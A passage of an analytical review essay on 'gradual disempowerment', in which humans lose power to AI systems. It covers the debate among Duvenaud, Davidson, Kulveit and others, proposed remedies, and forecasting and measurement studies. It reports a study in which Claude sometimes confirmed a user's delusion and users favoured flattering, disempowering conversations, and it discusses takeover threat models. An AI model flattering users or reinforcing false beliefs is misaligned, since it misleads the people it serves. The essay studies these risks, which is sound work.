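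When Turner asked what people could offer AI systems in trade, Barnett answered that people could live off property, as retirees do, under the protection of the law. Barnett argued that the law already protects individuals, though each is far weaker than the rest of society combined. Turner doubted that chimpanzees could have set up laws to keep humans out of their habitat. Another difficulty with Barnett's comparison is that people support laws protecting weak individuals partly because they need that protection themselves, and AI systems that collectively held power might not.

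On LessWrong, Duvenaud answered a similar proposal, that people should widen their moral circle and gradually share control with AI. He called it "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". Any takeover looks desirable to people who change their values to suit the winner, and the winner may not care about them in return. This argument would not be enough to answer Barnett, who cares about minds that can feel, whether or not they win.

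Duvenaud has a better argument in the interview with Wiblin. He argues that people who keep control can still choose to create beings they admire, whereas if competition decides, the future may go to something that only grows for growth's sake. Wiblin objected that a future no human endorsed could still be good, if some things are objectively valuable or if AI preferences count. Duvenaud considers it a "weird corner case" that people would die by accident and leave behind a world they would have wanted. His argument is a strong reason to avoid the unintended handover that Fenwick fears, but it is less persuasive if only a few oligarchs would keep control.

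### What the probability estimates cover

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, disagrees sharply with Davidson about what happens if alignment succeeds. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even when AI is aligned to its users and developers, and thinks humans probably wouldn't survive it for long. Neither he nor Davidson puts a probability on it.

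Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, but by doom he means a world that has lost almost everything he values, whatever the cause, so this is not his probability of gradual disempowerment. In the future he considers most likely, people get some way into gradual disempowerment and then fail to align AI, or a faster takeover comes first. His estimate also depends heavily on his values. If he thought a world of flourishing competition between machines was good, he would lower it to 5–10% without changing what he expects to happen, and his main remaining fear would be a permanent ruler with the wrong values.

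## What the profile proposes and whether it would help

Fenwick guesses that the best way to help is to do research that clarifies the problem, at a university, think tank or non-profit institute. The profile suggests backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as well as machine learning. It names four places that might offer such work: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), Forethought, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities. ACS led the work on the Kulveit paper, and the profile discloses Coefficient Giving as a funder of 80,000 Hours. Policy work comes later, once researchers better understand the threat and the possible remedies. Until then, Fenwick suggests, someone could start a career in AI governance and follow the research.

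The choice of disciplines makes sense. Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told Wiblin that he was an amateur in these subjects and hoped sociologists, historians and economists would feel "baited" into doing better. He complained that most economists' models only consider machines that complement human workers. But in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took the problem seriously, and added that a project spanning so many disciplines is hard to pitch as a grant proposal. A young economist who takes Fenwick's advice may therefore struggle to find a supervisor or a grant. The profile doesn't mention this difficulty or suggest which questions to start with.

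### Four groups of remedies

Fenwick also passes on ten short suggestions from the Kulveit paper, under four headings, without assessing how well any of them would work.

The first heading is measurement. At the bank that lets software plan its strategy, a regulator could record how often the directors reject the software's advice and what happens to the share price when they do. If rejections fell from fifty a year to none, the directors might have lost control, or the advice might have improved. The regulator would have to find out whether the directors still felt free to refuse, and they may not want to admit that they don't. Even a perfect measure would only give a warning, and somebody would have to act on it.

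Other proposals would limit what AI may do. A law could require a human loan officer to approve every mortgage refusal, so that the bank still needed someone who could object. But an officer with 400 files a day would soon approve whatever the software recommended, and one with time to read them would make the bank slower and more expensive than its foreign competitors. Kulveit and colleagues admit that limits on AI are mostly stopgaps, because they sacrifice value and need international coordination. Fenwick doesn't mention this. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that it would very likely be bad to stop AI from replacing people even after strong evidence that it was deeply aligned, and many of the paper's suggestions seem to him to lean toward doing so.

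Davidson is more sympathetic to the proposal to strengthen human control by giving people AI delegates. A delegate might read a 2,000-page planning bill overnight, find that it would let a developer close its owner's street, and argue against the bill at a hearing where the developer also had an AI. Davidson thinks that if everyone had an AI representing their political interests, this could fix many of the problems with overseeing government. The delegates would need to be loyal, though, and Kulveit points out that a powerful company or a government will probably have built them. Even loyal delegates could fail to agree. One of the paper's co-authors, commenting on Davidson's post, noted that parties who cooperate usually still have to bargain over the gains, and that there is no clearly correct way to split them.

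The last group, system-wide alignment, is the vaguest. It aims to keep whole systems of people and AI serving human values, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment". So far it is a research programme. One approach is to fill a simulated village or small economy with language models, change the rules, and see which arrangements last. Duvenaud likes this work but calls the simulations "ridiculously oversimplified". A rule that keeps a simulated village stable might fail in a country where companies can lobby to change it.

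Game theory offers another way to study such systems. In the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud describes a workshop he helped to organise on whether any good stable arrangement exists for people after AGI. One speaker argued that competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare, because an arms race takes money from the poor. Another participant replied with a model in which two rival powers can both keep spending heavily on welfare. Researchers could investigate this disagreement, for example by checking whether the model's result still holds when a third power joins the race.

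### Redistribution and dependence on the state

Taxing AI revenue is the clearest case of a remedy that shifts the burden of keeping people in power from the economy to the state. In the earlier example, the tax maintained the workers' incomes but left them little to fall back on if the state stopped paying.

Kulveit calls this a shell game because people answer each worry by pointing to a different safeguard. When told that they may lose their economic power, he writes, they answer that the state will redistribute. When told that the state may lose interest in them, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will prevent it. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but all these systems would be growing less dependent on people at the same time. The criticism is fair against anyone who relies on a single safeguard, but it doesn't show that several partly working safeguards would fail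 together.

Duvenaud expects redistribution to change politics too. When people create their own wealth, a neighbour's success does them little harm. If everyone lives on payments from a fund they can't enlarge, they become "like a bunch of baby birds cheeping", and more for one means less for another. The government would also have to decide whose way of life deserved support. Duvenaud concedes that people might instead campaign together for a larger payment for everyone.

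*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, draws on the same worry to argue that governments must tax AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models process, before they lose their incentive to care about citizens. As evidence it claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. These two countries are better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment, because they show that a state funded by oil can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say.

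Davidson suggests reducing the dependence by having the state give everyone money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have their own income and would not need a new decision each year to redistribute money.

Some invented figures illustrate how long this might take. Suppose the workers in the earlier example need 60 a year and investments return 5%. They would have to own 1,200 of capital, four times the country's annual output. If the government set aside 30 a year for them on top of their payments, and they reinvested all the returns, they would have enough in about 23 years. At a 20% return, which an AI boom might bring, they would need only 300, which would take about six years. Until then they would depend on the state as much as before. Afterwards they would still need it to protect their property, the issue that started the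 dispute over ownership. The government may also find it hard to collect the money. A commenter on Davidson's post expected machine income to be about as difficult to tax as corporate income, because machines could blur the line between consumption, trade and investment.

### Whether the problem can wait

Fenwick's remaining doubt is whether good solutions exist, and nobody has shown that they do. This uncertainty also affects what people choose to work on. A researcher commenting on Kulveit's shell-games post could not refute the argument but noticed an "impulse to dismiss" it, because they had many ideas for aligning individual AI systems and none for this problem.

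So far, though, very few people have looked for solutions. Duvenaud says the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had no proposal when he agreed to speak at the workshop, and then came up with one. Steinhardt suggested filling the internet with examples of AI systems doing valuable work in a moral way, so that any future model trained on internet text would be roughly aligned by default. Duvenaud doesn't think this would fully solve any problem. It also targets the behaviour of individual systems, so it would do little about well-behaved AI that makes workers unnecessary. Still, Steinhardt came up with it after a single invitation, which is some reason to think there are few ideas partly because few people are working on the problem.

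Davidson has a stronger argument against starting now. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful people or systems will be resisting any response. Gradual disempowerment is slower, so people will understand it much better once it begins, and they will have powerful AI to help them. If everyone were on course to lose everything, they would also have an enormous incentive to stop it. He concludes that most of the work should wait, though he agrees the problem will deserve attention while it is happening.

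Duvenaud answers that forecasting, government and coordination have to improve before people lose practical power, because later it may be obvious to everyone that listening to humans brings no advantage. Kulveit doubts the AI help will be neutral when it arrives, because weaker AI systems will by then have changed the companies and governments that build the stronger ones, and therefore the goals those stronger systems are built to pursue. Another co-author thinks the process has already begun, with the race between AI developers.

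Davidson's argument is strongest for detailed rules. Nobody in 2026 can write a sensible law on how AI delegates should negotiate, and an uninformed draft might do harm. The argument is weaker for anything that people can get only while they still have bargaining power, such as his own investment scheme. A government has more reason to set up the scheme while it still needs its workers, so the scheme would have to start early.

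However, Duvenaud concedes that better institutions are not a neglected goal, which weakens the case for a new field. "No one's against better institutions, basically", he says. He considers it neglected to redesign institutions using language models, and to do so on the assumption that institutions may determine whether the future is good at all. He thinks this work is even shorter of people and money than research on keeping AI under control, but also "way harder to make progress on". In 80,000 Hours' terms, that makes it more neglected but less solvable.

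### Attempts to measure and forecast it

Duvenaud told Wiblin in August 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Duvenaud said it would be difficult because measuring whether people can still advance their interests requires researchers to define what a group wants and work out what would have happened otherwise. The *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, which Metaculus built with the watchdog group Bright Line Watch, is easier to produce because forecasters can predict definite events, such as whether a court will refer officials for contempt. A company's gradual loss of control over its own strategy may never produce such an event.

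Duvenaud has made more progress on forecasting. His plan was to train a language model only on text from before a certain date, ask it how likely later headlines were, and improve the questioning method until the forecasts got better. Researchers could then use the same method with a current model to forecast the next decade.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released such a model, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how improbable each one was under the model, in bits per byte of text. A description gains one bit every time its probability halves, so a rise of 0.2 bits per byte makes a 100-byte sentence about a million times less likely. The bits per byte rose for events after 1930, most clearly for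 those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a first step towards forecasting, since a sentence about television may score high because the word is unfamiliar, whether or not the event was predictable.

Some later text also got into the training data. An earlier version had information about Roosevelt's New Deal, and the released one has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Yet according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, talkie's answers treat a second world war as unlikely and describe 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. Levine and colleagues planned much larger versions. They thank Coefficient Giving and Anthropic for funding and computing power.

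*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they could not match commercial models when they had to write the answers. Duvenaud's plan relies mainly on the first ability, so this is moderately good news for it. A more serious problem is that no period in the training data contains an economy that can do without human workers, so a method that would have predicted the 1940s well could still fail to predict what would happen in such an economy.

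*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of how real conversations with AI might disempower people. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and the other two authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had co-written the Kulveit paper. The researchers call someone "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

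About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm and found that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions out of line with their values in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

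These rates are less certain than they look. The rating model came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The researchers consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell it. But mistaken ratings could make the figures too high.

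Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the people giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports one step in Davidson's best case for the paper, in which customers prefer AI that flatters them and companies supply it.

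But the study measures something quite different from gradual disempowerment. A former teller who understands the world perfectly and lives by their own values, but has no influence over the economy, would not count as situationally disempowered. Someone who lets Claude write all their love letters might count, even if they keep their job and their vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two are linked, because people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their members' values less well, important work could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require studying what such teams produce at work, which a week of consumer chats can't show.

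### Who has taken up the subject

Nobody appears to have published a direct response to Fenwick's profile by early December 2026. The paper has had more attention. Chakravorty and Erwan (2025) explained its thesis for BlueDot Impact in *Gradual disempowerment summary*, and Duvenaud discussed it again in December 2025 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*. The workshop, the planned index, talkie and the Claude study all involved at least one of the paper's authors, so they are better evidence that the group has kept working than that the idea has spread.

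In 2025 MacAskill urged effective altruists to make the transition to a society with AGI a major focus. His illustrative list of 16 areas to work on included gradual disempowerment, alongside AI-enabled coups, democracy and the welfare of digital minds. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside its traditional causes, rising to 30% or more. But he warned that the newer areas do not yet have enough organisations and fellowships to employ many people, and he expected most people to follow other careers until the areas were ready. Fenwick's advice on AI governance is similar.

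The replies to MacAskill were mixed. One commenter thought that gradual disempowerment was a coherent idea but too unlikely to deserve much time or money, largely for Davidson's reason that mild misalignment would not last. Another, who was working on the problem, worried that effective altruists' tendency to judge actions by their consequences for individuals could make them overlook power moving from individuals to larger structures. This commenter would not have wanted to double the number of people in the field if they all had this outlook.
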